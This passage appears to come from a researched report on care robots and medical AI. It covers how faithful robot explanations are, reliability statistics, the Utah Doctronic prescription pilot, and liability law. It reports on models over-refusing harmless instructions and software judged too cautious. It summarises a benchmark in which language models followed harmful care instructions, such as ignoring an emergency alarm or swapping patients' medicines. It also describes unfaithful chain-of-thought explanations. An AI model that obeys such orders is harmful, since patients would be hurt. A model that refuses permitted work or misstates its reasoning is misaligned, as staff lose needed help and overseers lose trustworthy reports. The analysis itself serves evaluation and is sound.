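| Five specialised explainers, answers combined | 92% | 32% |
| One specialised explainer, chosen to fit the question | 97% | 7% |

The specialised explainers use different methods. The one for asking people for help produces counterfactuals from a model of causes and effects, while the one for navigation applies a language model mainly to the navigation logs. Combining all five answers often added a false cause to the true one. When the robot was on its charger, the combined explanation included both the true cause, that charging had disabled navigation, and a nonexistent mistake in the robot's plan.

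Three of the researchers rated the explanations without knowing which method had produced them, and they rarely disagreed. The 97 per cent figure is impressive, but mostly covers events such as blocked paths and failed requests. Only one of the 20 situations involved a decision by a learned predictor, a small program that recommends pizzas. Love and colleagues used LIME to find the ingredient that mattered most. A fall detector with millions of learned numbers would be a much harder test.

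### Whether a flawed explanation still helps people find errors

Some people would argue that an unfaithful explanation can still be useful, because an odd one can lead engineers to a fault. If the robot says it called the nurse because the patient was climbing out of bed, and the patient is asleep, the nurse has found a broken sensor in seconds. Barez and colleagues accept part of this argument. They want developers to keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring. They think a chain of thought that merely leaves out a shortcut can be useful if someone validates it, but that one describing a decision process other than the real one is actively misleading.

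They give the example of a self-driving car that detects a cyclist but classifies him as a road sign. If the car's explanation is that there were no obstacles ahead, engineers may spend their time looking for a fault in the wrong place. The robot's explanation for the missed dose could also mislead a hospital, and it sounds so reasonable that nobody would look for a fault at all.

The reply is therefore right about explanations that sound wrong. They give people a reason to investigate, and engineers who can rerun the software lose little if the lead turns out to be false. An explanation that sounds right is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, and a nurse at the bedside cannot rerun the software to check.

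Flawed explanations are also better for finding a fault than for measuring it. Suppose the motion sensor causes 100 needless calls in a month, and the robot attributes 30 of them to the sensor's alarm and the other 70 to missed doses. Thirty reports would be enough to make an engineer inspect the sensor. But a manager who counted the explanations would conclude that missed doses were the bigger problem, and might have the robot remind patients more often instead of replacing the sensor.

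## Can a care robot's reliability be shown before it harms someone?

To measure a care robot's faults, somebody has to compare its decisions with what patients turned out to need, because counting its explanations doesn't show how often it is wrong. The hospital should ideally finish this comparison before any patient is harmed. That is feasible for common, mild mistakes, but ruling out rare, serious ones takes a large number of cases.

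### What 250 cases without an error can show

Suppose nurses review 250 of the robot's decisions about refused tablets and find no serious error. The robot may still make one occasionally. If each decision independently has a chance *p* of being a serious error, the chance of finding none in *n* decisions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of *p* that would produce no errors less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^250 equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 0.012, so the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, the robot would make about 120 serious errors in 10,000 refusals.

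Dividing 3 by the number of error-free cases gives nearly the same answer with less work.

| Cases without a serious error | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1 in 83 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If the nurses found one serious error, they would need about 47,000 cases, not 30,000, to support a claim that the serious error rate is below 1 in 10,000.

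If each of the hospital's thirty robots met one refusal a day, it would take 1,000 days to reach 30,000 refusals. The Finnish dispensers offer nearly 48,000 doses a month, so they pass 30,000 in less than three weeks. But an error-free case counts only if somebody would have noticed an error, and staff supervise just over 800 of those doses a month. It would take about three years to reach 30,000 supervised doses.

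The calculation also holds only if future patients resemble the ones in the test. If only 10 of the 250 patients had slurred speech, the error rate for such patients could still be as high as 26 per cent, even with no errors in those ten cases.

Software errors are often not independent either, because the same conditions tend to produce the same error. The fault in the Finnish dispensers' alarms appeared only when an administrator had added someone without an e-mail address. Sending thirty thousand alarms to complete lists would not have revealed it. Testers therefore have to create conditions that might cause errors, for example by leaving fields blank, turning on a television or unplugging the charger. Such tests can reveal a fault in minutes, but they don't show how often patients will encounter it.

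### Why most fall alarms may be false

A fall detector can look accurate even if most of its alarms send nurses to people who haven't fallen. Its sensitivity is the share of falls it detects, and its specificity is the share of fall-free days on which it raises no alarm. The table shows what happens over 100,000 days of use in three invented settings if both are 95 per cent.

| Setting | Days with a fall | True alarms | False alarms | False alarms for each true one |
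|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test, a fall in half the recordings | 50,000 | 47,500 | 2,500 | 0.05 |
| Ward for patients at high risk, a fall on 1 day in 100 | 1,000 | 950 | 4,950 | 5 |
| Care home, a fall on 1 day in 1,000 | 100 | 95 | 4,995 | 53 |

The detector is equally good in all three places. False alarms outnumber true ones in the care home because a false alarm can occur on many more days than a true one. In a home with 100 residents, staff would answer about five false alarms a day and one true alarm every ten or eleven days. To bring the ratio down to about one to one, the developer would have to raise the specificity to 99.9 per cent.

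The robot could also ask, "Are you all right?" before it calls anyone. If nine out of ten residents who hadn't fallen said yes, the false alarms would drop to about 500, or five for each true one. But some people who have fallen say they are fine. If one in ten did so and the robot didn't call for help, the falls that went without help would rise from 5 in 100 to about 15 in 100.

The care home can measure false alarms fairly quickly and without risk by sending the detector's alarms only to a log for two weeks while staff watch for falls as usual. It would collect about 70 false alarms in that time. Missed falls take much longer to measure, because the home would have only one or two falls in total, detected or missed, over the same period.

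### Language models given harmful instructions

Testers can look for dangerous behaviour much faster in a simulation, and without hurting anyone. For *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, two researchers in Japan gave 72 language models 270 harmful instructions, 30 in each of nine categories. One instruction told the robot to ignore an emergency alarm, and another told it to give patient A the medicine labelled for patient B. A separate model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each response violated any of the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

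On average, the models violated at least one principle in 54.4 per cent of cases. The best model did so in 6.3 per cent (17 of 270) and the worst in 98.1 per cent. The median was 23.7 per cent for the 26 proprietary models, which people use through the developer's own service, and 72.8 per cent for the 46 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Rules on patient data may discourage hospitals from sending information to an outside company, but the models they can run on their own computers did worse.

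Larger and more recent models generally did better. Extra training on medical material made no reliable difference. Of 14 medical models compared with their closest general models, only 7 had a lower violation rate. On average, the medical models' rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The models refused instructions to steal supplies or break equipment more often than instructions to delay an emergency response or tamper with a device. One reason may be that the second group sounds more like ordinary hospital work. For example, one instruction was to raise the oxygen supply on a life-support machine immediately, which would be dangerous coming from a visitor but might be right coming from a doctor. A model can't reliably tell these cases apart without information about who is speaking, so a hospital might do better to block such actions with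 a fixed rule than to rely on the model to refuse them.

A robot that refused every instruction would have a violation rate of zero but would be useless. To check for excessive refusal, the researchers rewrote each harmful instruction as a harmless one. The models refused an average of 11.9 per cent of these. Across all 72 models, following harmful instructions was not clearly related to refusing harmless ones. Among the seven Claude models and the seven Gemini models, though, the versions that followed fewer harmful instructions tended to refuse more harmless ones.

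These numbers are better for comparing models than for predicting what a robot would do on a ward. The researchers tested only the models' plans and assumed the robot would carry them out correctly. They compared 45 of the automatic judgements with their own and found them consistent, but most of the instructions also came from models in the GPT family, so the test may miss the same problems that those models miss. They switched off extended reasoning wherever they could, which may have lowered some models' scores. The newest models tested date from April 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since. If the trend in the data has continued, these violate fewer principles.

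The test also covers a different problem from the refused tablet, because all 270 instructions asked for something harmful and that patient only said "no". A planner could refuse every harmful instruction and still wait too long after mishearing "shaky" as "sleepy". And 30 instructions per category is a small sample for ruling out rare failures. If a model handled all 30 emergency instructions safely, its failure rate on similar ones could still be about 10 per cent.

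### What studies of talking robots have measured

Evidence from real patients could fill some of these gaps, but researchers have mostly measured other things. Qiu and colleagues reviewed care robots that use foundation models (large models trained on broad data, such as language models). Most of the studies measured whether people liked the robot, kept talking to it or took part in an activity. In one study, older adults who did thinking exercises with a robot for five weeks gave richer descriptions of pictures and repeated themselves less in a word-listing task. These results are encouraging, but Qiu and colleagues found little evidence of changes in illness or in how independently people could live.

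Adding a language model made some robots easier to use. In a geriatric day-care unit, a robot's score on a standard usability scale rose from 47.9 to 69.3 out of 100 over successive versions, and it misunderstood people less often after the team added the model. But many studies in the review had no comparison with a scripted robot, a human helper or usual care, so it is unclear whether people benefited from the language model, the robot's body or the novelty of having a visitor.

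Care robots can fail in the same ways as ordinary voice assistants. A companion robot that talked with older adults in Sweden interrupted them, answered slowly, repeated itself and gave outdated information. In a dementia study, people found a robot harder to use than a smart speaker or a face on a tablet because they had to remember a name to activate it. These problems would matter when a patient refuses a pill, because a robot that she must activate by name may not hear her say that she feels ill.

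Few of the studies reported how often the robot failed, nearly failed or had to call on a person. In one that did, 47 per cent of users' logged remarks led to a fallback, a safe stock response used when the software has low confidence in its interpretation. A fallback is usually better than a guess, but its drawback depends on the response chosen. A patient in trouble may give up if the robot only says "Sorry, could you say that again?", while a robot that called a nurse instead would, at that rate, do so for almost half of what patients say.

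Many of the people in the tests were also unlike the intended patients. Non-disabled adults tested a robot that feeds people, and some researchers tested dementia systems on invented patients. In other studies, a hidden person did part of the work that the robot would eventually do alone. This is a sensible way to try out a design, but the results then partly reflect the hidden person's skill. A hospital assessing reliability should ask which steps the robot performed by itself.

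### A prescription pilot in Utah

A chatbot in Utah already makes recommendations about medicine for real patients, and the state has published some of the results. It is software rather than a robot. Its developer, Doctronic, launched it in January 2026 under an agreement that temporarily relaxes the state's rules on who may authorise a prescription.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how a prescription renewal works. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine. The software checks the prescription against a pharmacy database, then asks whether the medicine is working and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses, allergies or other medicines. If everything fits the clinical guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days.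 Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug.

The state planned to withdraw human review gradually. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) lists three phases:

1. A doctor reviews and approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. The software sends the renewal itself, and a doctor reviews it soon afterwards.
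3. Doctors review a random sample of renewals.

Doctronic must show consistent safety in each phase before it moves to the next.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months, all in phase one. The software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91 per cent of them. In the other 9 per cent, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors approved the renewal in 97 per cent of cases. The next table gives these figures per 1,000 requests.

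| Software's decision | Doctors' judgement | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend renewal | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Recommend renewal | First doctor wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| Recommend renewal | Neither doctor approved without more information | 22 |
| Pass to a doctor | Doctor agreed that this was appropriate | 193 |
| Pass to a doctor | Doctor thought this was too cautious | 87 |

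The 97 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks because the second doctor reviewed only the cases that the first had doubted, which could raise the score but never lower it. If the second doctor had reviewed every recommendation and also approved 91 per cent, including the same two-thirds of the doubtful cases, only about 85 per cent would have had both doctors' approval.

The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic. They also knew what the software had recommended, which may have influenced them. A stricter test would have outside doctors decide each case before seeing the software's recommendation, and then compare the two.

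A more basic problem is that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the doctor and the software could agree and both be wrong. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that the pharmacy database lacks recent test results, hospital discharge notes and other details from a full medical record, and that such details matter most for long-term illness, which the pilot treats. The office still chose not to require access to the full record, partly because many existing ways of renewing a prescription don't require it either. A nurse who checked a care robot only by reading its log would have a similar problem. If the log contained the words "I feel sleepy", the nurse might agree that the robot was right to wait.

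The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that the reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. This is a fair standard, since no software can agree with two doctors who disagree. But this level of agreement doesn't show that either the doctors or the software would have caught the missing kidney problem.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that, after about three months, the office had heard of no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence yet that patients had benefited. Doctronic rated the risk from disagreements between the software and doctors as ranging from none to minor-to-moderate. But a doctor had to approve every renewal, so serious mistakes by the software might never have reached a patient. Phase one can therefore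 show that the software and a doctor are safe together, but to judge the software alone, the state needs to know what would have happened without the doctor. For that purpose, the 22 requests in every 1,000 that neither doctor would approve are the most important to examine.

### The licensing board's objection

The doctors and physician assistants on the state's licensing board learned about the pilot only after it had begun. In a letter of 20 April, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. They argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement about the dose, side effects and interactions with other medicines, and that without one a patient may stay on an unsuitable treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal.

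That reason applied only to phase one. For the later phases, the state said doctors would still review some or all renewals afterwards, and it could change or cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks. The two sides also disagreed about whether enough doctors were involved. State officials said several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before the launch. AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the pilot's five-member oversight board consisted of AI specialists and included no doctors.

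Some of the criticism led to changes. In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) noted that nobody planned an independent evaluation after the launch. Utah has since started one and formed a working group with the licensing board. It has also removed two drugs, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list of about 190 that the software may renew.

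The state also changed the test for leaving phase one. Doctronic could originally apply to move on after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines needs its own 250, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This is an improvement, because 250 renewals of blood-pressure tablets reveal little about antidepressants. However, even after 250 renewals in one group without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2 per cent, or 1,200 in every 100,000 renewals.

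Sampling in the later phases may not find such errors quickly. If one renewal in 1,000 is seriously wrong and doctors check a random 10 per cent of 5,000 renewals, they have a 61 per cent chance of seeing no serious error among the 500 they check, although the software has probably made about five. The same calculation would apply to a hospital that spot-checked its robots' decisions.

Doctronic was still in phase one seven months after the launch. The pilot's first term ran until October 2026, and the state must decide whether to extend it. Meanwhile, the state has gone further with other companies. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that on 5 October Nolla Health began using AI to issue first-time prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. A doctor reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go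 out and those for the next 400 within about a week. After that, a doctor checks at least 10 per cent each month. Nolla met the licensing board before the launch, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

If a system handled 500 patients without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent. That may be acceptable for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but it would not be for a blood thinner. Utah's AI office says it requires stronger evidence as the possible harm becomes greater and harder to reverse, and its memorandum proposes extra questions, laboratory tests and doctor's visits for patients who renew blood thinners through Doctronic.

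A hospital could limit its care robot in the same way. It might let the robot wait two hours after a patient refuses a vitamin tablet, but have it call a nurse at once about a refused Parkinson's tablet. The hospital would then need far less evidence about the robot's judgement, because the robot would use that judgement only where a mistake would do little harm. However, nurses would make more visits to patients who would have taken the tablet a few minutes later.

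### Testing again after a change

The results from Utah may become outdated if Doctronic changes its software. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune its system to approve more renewals, because doctors thought some of its decisions were too cautious. Suppose the tuned software recommended renewal in 80 of the 87 overcautious cases in every 1,000, but also in 10 of the 193 cases that did need a doctor. The approval rate would rise from 72 to 81 per cent. Once doctors no longer checked every renewal, ten more patients in every 1,000 might miss a needed review. The figures from the first five months could not include these missed reviews, because they were collected before the change.

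In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the Stanford health law scholar Michelle Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the tool first received. Utah's AI office said it welcomed overcaution in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it.

Even a small change to a model's instructions can have a large effect. In the tests of simulated health attendants, the researchers added a few sentences telling 17 of the least safe models to behave responsibly. The average violation rate fell only from 90.1 to 84.6 per cent, but one medical model went from refusing 7 per cent of harmless instructions to refusing 96.3 per cent. A hospital that made this change without testing it might find that its robots would hardly do anything.

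Replacing a model with a newer one can also increase refusals of harmless instructions. In the tests, two of the most recent Claude models refused 33.5 and 25.9 per cent of these instructions, more than other Claude models did. Among Gemini models, however, two older versions refused far more than later ones. A hospital can't assume that a newer model is better at everything, even if it is safer on average.

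Event recorders reduce the work of testing a software update. Suppose a hospital has stored the sensor readings from 30,000 evenings. Engineers can run the new software on all of them and list the evenings on which it decides differently from the old software. If there are 60, nurses can review just those in a day or two. Suppose they judge 50 of the new decisions better and 10 dangerously worse. The hospital would then know, before using the update with any patient, that it introduces a serious error on about one evening in 3,000.

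Comparing the old and new software on recordings can't reveal mistakes that both versions make. The comparison is also valid only until the new version acts differently from the old one. If the new version asks the patient again at 17:00, the recording can't show what she would have answered. If the robot uses a language model to plan its actions, engineers should first run the old version twice on the same recordings to see how many decisions differ by chance. If the update affects speech recognition, the recordings must also include raw audio.

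If a replay can't settle a question about the new version, the hospital can use it on one ward first, with nurses checking each decision as the doctors do in phase one of the Utah pilot. Moving the robot to a different ward calls for the same caution, even if the software stays the same.

Qiu and colleagues note that many care robots depend on proprietary models whose behaviour may vary between versions. If the supplier replaces the model, a robot could respond differently to a patient refusing a tablet, and the hospital may not know that anything has changed. The hospital therefore needs a contract that keeps the tested version running until staff have finished testing the next one.

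## Who is responsible when a robot's decision harms a patient?

A robot's decision may harm a patient even if the hospital carefully tests its robots and every update. Suppose the tablet in the refused-tablet case treats Parkinson's disease. As in the invented log, the robot mishears the patient's "shaky" as "sleepy" at 17:21 and keeps waiting. At 17:50 she gets up stiffly, falls in the bathroom, where the camera can't see her, and breaks her hip. The robot calls a nurse at 18:00 because its timer has ended. The patient could seek compensation from the nurse, the hospital, the robot's manufacturer or the company that supplied its speech recognition software.

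### Four possible claims

Liability rules differ between countries, but *Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) describes a common pattern. Clinicians are usually liable only for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Hospitals usually face claims under contract, where the law typically presumes fault unless the hospital proves it was careful. Manufacturers are liable for defective products even if they were not careless.

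To win against the nurse, the patient has to show that a conscientious nurse in his position would have come sooner. He received no alert before 18:00, so the dispute would be over whether he should have checked on her anyway. That depends on what he could have known before then. If a screen at the nurses' station showed "bed 12 refused tablet, waiting until 18:00", he had a warning. If the robot displayed nothing, he had no sign that she hadn't taken her tablet, and it would be hard to call him careless.

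The hospital chose the robot, put it on the ward and accepted a waiting time of 120 minutes. The robot's log doesn't show who chose that number or on what evidence. If the law presumes fault, the hospital has to prove that it was careful, and it can't do so without this record. Otherwise the patient has to prove fault, and the missing record weakens her case instead.

She has to prove a defect to hold the manufacturer liable. One misheard word is weak evidence, since all speech recognition makes mistakes. She would need to show that the robot misheard people with soft or slurred voices more often than patients should have to accept, or that a safer design would have called a nurse after any complaint that followed a refusal. She doesn't have the robot's error rates, though the manufacturer probably does. Wei and colleagues also warn that a court might regard a diagnostic program that overlooks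 a tumour as performing poorly rather than as unsafe.

The software supplier can reply that its program worked correctly and that the manufacturer fitted a poor microphone, while the manufacturer can blame the program. If a language model planner made the decision to wait, both companies can argue that the planner might have waited even if it had received the word "shaky". Engineers would have to replay the stored audio to find out.

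Whichever defendant she sues, the patient must also show that an earlier call would have prevented her fall. Suppose that 30 of every 100 patients in her condition fall if nobody comes before 18:00, and 12 fall if a nurse comes at 17:25. A visit would then prevent 18 of the 30 falls, so there is a 60 per cent chance that it would have prevented hers. A court that asks whether this was more likely than not would accept her claim. If 20 patients would have fallen despite the visit, the chance is only 10 in 30, and she would lose. France, Italy and many US states allow compensation for a "loss of chance", which might give her about a third of the full amount. Even a perfect explanation of the robot's decision would not provide these figures, because they concern the risk of falls in Parkinson's disease.

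Proving a defect in a complex product is expensive, so patients often sue someone other than the manufacturer. Wei and colleagues cite a study that found only 547 product liability cases across 25 EU countries between 2000 and 2016. They expect patients to bring claims against the clinician or the hospital when several parties might be responsible.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

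In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. On his account, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough. Neither the makers nor the operators of a machine that learns from experience can fully predict or control what it will do later. The machine can't bear responsibility itself, so it may cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

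How well this argument fits the broken hip depends on how the robot made its decision. If it followed a fixed rule, somebody chose 120 minutes and could have chosen 60, so there is hardly a gap in responsibility. The argument fits better if a planner generated the rule that patients who sound sleepy should be left alone, because its designers may never have considered the case.

The main objection to Matthias's argument is that organisations can assign responsibility in advance. People often accept responsibility for things they can't fully predict, as dog owners do. A hospital can name the doctor who approves each waiting time and the engineer who approves each update, and its contract can make the manufacturer pay for harm from misheard speech. Utah's agreement with Doctronic, for instance, specifies when a doctor must review the software's decisions. Such arrangements can ensure that somebody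 investigates and pays, but they don't show that this person did anything wrong, so Matthias's argument still applies to blame. For a patient with a broken hip, compensation and a safer robot are probably more important than finding someone to blame.

Assigning responsibility in advance can also make things worse if the hospital assigns it to someone with no power over the outcome. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame, protecting the technology and its makers.

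Kimani (2026), in *Care ethics and the transformation of care*, applies this idea to care robots. She argues that clinicians take the blame for failures that began in the design of a system or in a hospital's decision to use it. She draws on a study by Elish and Tim Hwang of lawsuits over aircraft autopilots, which found that courts and the public kept focusing on the pilot even as control passed to machines. Kimani's argument is conceptual, and she gives no figures on how often nurses are blamed for robots' mistakes. But the cost of proving a defect gives patients a practical reason to sue the nurse, whatever they think of his conduct.

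A hospital policy that "the nurse remains responsible for every patient at all times" would formally fill the responsibility gap, but nurses would be blamed for harm they could not prevent. To avoid this, the hospital could ask whether the nurse had the information, time and authority to prevent the harm. The nurse had no information from the robot between 16:00 and 18:00, so whoever designed or approved the wait should be responsible for it.

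### Sharing accountability

It may be hard to hold one organisation responsible when a robot's decision harms a patient. Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, argue that clinicians and AI developers should share accountability for a decision that both influenced. They treat accountability as a relationship in which patients delegate their care to others, who must justify what they do to an authority that can question and sanction them. In medical AI, the hospital, the developer and whoever supplied the data often answer to different authorities, and no single body oversees them all, so each can blame the others.

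Their framework has three tiers:

| Tier | What somebody must justify | Example for the refused tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The quality of the data, the model and the treatment plan | Error rates for patients with slurred speech |
| Process | How people developed, tested and introduced the system | A record of who approved 120 minutes, and why |
| Decision | What happened to one patient | The log and an explanation of why the robot waited |

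Bagave and colleagues treat explanation as one tool among several. It belongs mainly to the decision tier, where it helps developers and clinicians exchange information. It can't replace an audit of the training data or a record of the hospital's choices. The patient's four claims also require more than explanation, since several of the facts she needs come from the upper two rows.

Bagave and colleagues base their case for shared accountability on two conditions for holding someone responsible, which resemble Matthias's. The person must have had enough control over the decision and understood it well enough. AI weakens both control and understanding, even when a clinician formally makes the decision. But Bagave and colleagues have not tested their framework in a hospital, and they leave open how much accountability each party should bear. "Joint" accountability could become another way for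 everyone to avoid being held accountable. The patient is better protected if she can hold any one party fully accountable and leave the parties to divide the cost afterwards.

### The Oracle and the AI Colleague

Explanations can also change who pays damages. Wei and colleagues compare two imaginary, non-robotic diagnostic systems. The "Oracle" gives a conclusion without reasons, while the "AI Colleague" justifies its conclusions as precisely as a doctor would.

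A clinician who agrees with a wrong Oracle can argue in his defence that the machine's agreement shows he wasn't careless, or that a defective machine misled him. The manufacturer may then share the liability or bear all of it. If he overrides an Oracle that turns out to be right, he alone is liable.

Let *p* be the probability that the Oracle is right, *L* the full cost of liability, and *s* the share the clinician bears when both are wrong. His expected liability is (1 − *p*)*sL* if he always agrees and *pL* if he always disagrees. Agreeing therefore costs him less whenever *p* is greater than *s*/(1 + *s*). If he would bear half the liability, agreeing costs him less whenever the Oracle is right more than a third of the time.

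Defensive medicine means treating patients in ways that protect the clinician from lawsuits, such as ordering needless tests. Wei and colleagues describe a new form, in which the clinician follows the machine's answer instead of his own judgement because that is legally safer for him, even if it isn't safer for the patient.

With the AI Colleague, the clinician loses his defence because he could have examined the reasoning. He bears full liability if he accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one, which gives him a reason to check. In the model, he detects a wrong answer with probability *kpE*, where *k* is his diligence and *E* is how explainable the system is, both between 0 and 1. He wrongly rejects a right answer with probability (1 − *k*)(1 − *pE*).

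The table applies these formulas to an Oracle that is right 70 per cent of the time and a fairly diligent clinician (*k* = 0.8), assuming the clinician bears half the liability for agreeing with the Oracle when it is wrong.

| System and strategy | Clinician's expected liability | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, always agree | 0.15*L* | 30% |
| Oracle, always disagree | 0.70*L* | 70% |
| AI Colleague, always agree | 0.30*L* | 30% |
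| AI Colleague, check a full explanation (*E* = 1) | 0.17*L* | 17% |
| AI Colleague, check a partial explanation (*E* = 0.5) | 0.31*L* | 31% |

Checking a full explanation is worthwhile for any clinician whose diligence exceeds 0.5. For a partial explanation, the threshold is about 0.81, so the clinician in the table would do slightly better to agree without checking. The patient does best when the clinician checks a full explanation. But the clinician's own liability is then slightly higher than if he had obeyed the Oracle, so he has a selfish reason to prefer the Oracle, which explains nothing.

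These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The formula for detecting errors is a guess about how explanations work, and the experiments with skin photographs and chest X-rays suggest that people often fail to notice a wrong answer even with an explanation. The model also treats the two kinds of mistake as equally serious. If a care robot reports that a patient needs no visit, a nurse who ignores it loses a few minutes. A nurse who feared a lawsuit would therefore visit everyone instead of obeying the robot, and a hospital with the same fear might set its robots to call about every refusal.

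The robot in the refused-tablet case also differs from both imaginary systems because it decides which cases the nurse sees. Wei and colleagues cite radiology research suggesting that doctors judge most independently when the software gives its opinion after theirs. Doctors are less likely to correct software that reads the images first or filters out the ones it considers normal, and a robot that waits without alerting the nurse filters cases in the same way.

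### Whether an explanation protects the nurse

An explanation could help a nurse defend himself by showing that he relied on something sensible, but it could also be used against him as proof that he had been warned. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025) offers some evidence on warnings, though it involved neither robots nor explanations. Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults, acting as mock jurors, to judge an imaginary radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer.

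When the radiologist missed a brain bleed, 73 per cent of participants sided with the patient if the AI had found it, and 50 per cent did if the AI had missed it too. For the lung cancer, the figures were 79 and 64 per cent. Clinicians therefore seem somewhat better protected when they agree with a wrong AI than when they override a right one, as assumed in the Oracle model. In the brain-bleed case, participants were less inclined to blame the radiologist for overriding the AI if they learned how often it raised false alarms.

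For a nurse, a logged alert that reads "refused Parkinson's tablet, says she feels shaky" would probably have the same effect as the AI's correct finding. If he ignored it, jurors could read the specific warning he had received. Ignoring a bare "bed 12, medium priority" would be easier to excuse. If he came at once, the detailed alert would help him. An explanation seems likely to protect a nurse who acts on a good reason and count against one who ignores it, but nobody can infer the size of that effect on nurses from a study of radiologists.

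Liability is harder to assign when the explanation itself is wrong. Wei and colleagues argue that the manufacturer alone should be liable if the stated reasons don't match how the system reached its conclusion and a diligent clinician couldn't have noticed. This is fair, but the nurse would have to prove the mismatch, and as with the faulty motion sensor, that may require engineers to rerun the software. Until they do, the explanation might look reasonable to a court, and the nurse might seem at fault for not questioning it.

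Wei and colleagues write that once a system is accurate enough for certification, explaining it matters more to the manufacturer than making it more accurate, because the explanation transfers responsibility to the clinician. They welcome this as a way to keep clinicians in control. But it also gives the manufacturer a reason to add explanations that look checkable and aren't, which would leave nurses to take the blame for the system's errors. Before blaming a nurse for missing an error, a court should therefore ask whether nurses in the same position catch such errors in practice.

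### What European law provides in December 2026

Several EU laws affect the patient's case, but some of the most relevant provisions do not apply yet. The table shows the law as of 5 December 2026.

| Law | What it provides | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| New Product Liability Directive | Compensation, access to evidence, presumptions that help the patient | Products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 |
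| AI Act, general transparency | People must know that they are dealing with an AI | Since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses listed in Annex III | Logs, oversight, instructions and a right to an explanation | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk medical devices | Logs, oversight and instructions | From 2 August 2028, unless legislators change this |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Access to personal data and information about automated decisions | Since 2018 |

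*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) is the European Union's new Product Liability Directive. A robot that reached the hospital in November 2026 stays under the 1985 directive. Both directives require the patient to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the 1985 directive has none of the new provisions on evidence.

The new directive treats software as a product. If defective speech recognition makes the robot defective, the patient can claim against the manufacturers of both the robot and the software, and each can be liable for the full amount. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the needs of its intended users, the effects of any learning after sale and, for a product meant to prevent harm, any failure to prevent it. This last factor partly addresses the concern that poor performance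 might not count as a defect, at least for a robot sold to summon help.

Once the patient has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence and to present it in an understandable form. The court must also protect trade secrets. The manufacturer might, for example, have to disclose error rates for slurred speech. But the duty covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, and the hospital is not usually a defendant under this directive. If only the hospital has the robot's log, the patient must obtain it another way.

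Under the directive, a court must presume that the robot was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the robot breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. It must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes these excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, but may find this difficult if it can't explain its robot's behavior, so opacity can weaken its case as well as the patient's.

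The patient has three years to sue from the time she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. An event recorder may overwrite the evidence long before the three years are up. The directive doesn't settle whether a manufacturer that allowed this has failed to disclose evidence or has none to disclose, so the hospital should copy the log as soon as somebody reports a fall.

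Under the European Union directive, a mistake by the nurse does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient for her broken hip, so she has less reason to seek compensation only from him. Her own fault can reduce that amount, and the manufacturer may argue that she was at fault for refusing the tablet. She could reply that people have a right to refuse medicine, and that the robot was there precisely to deal with refusals. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects caused by its own software updates, or by a failure to supply updates needed for safety.

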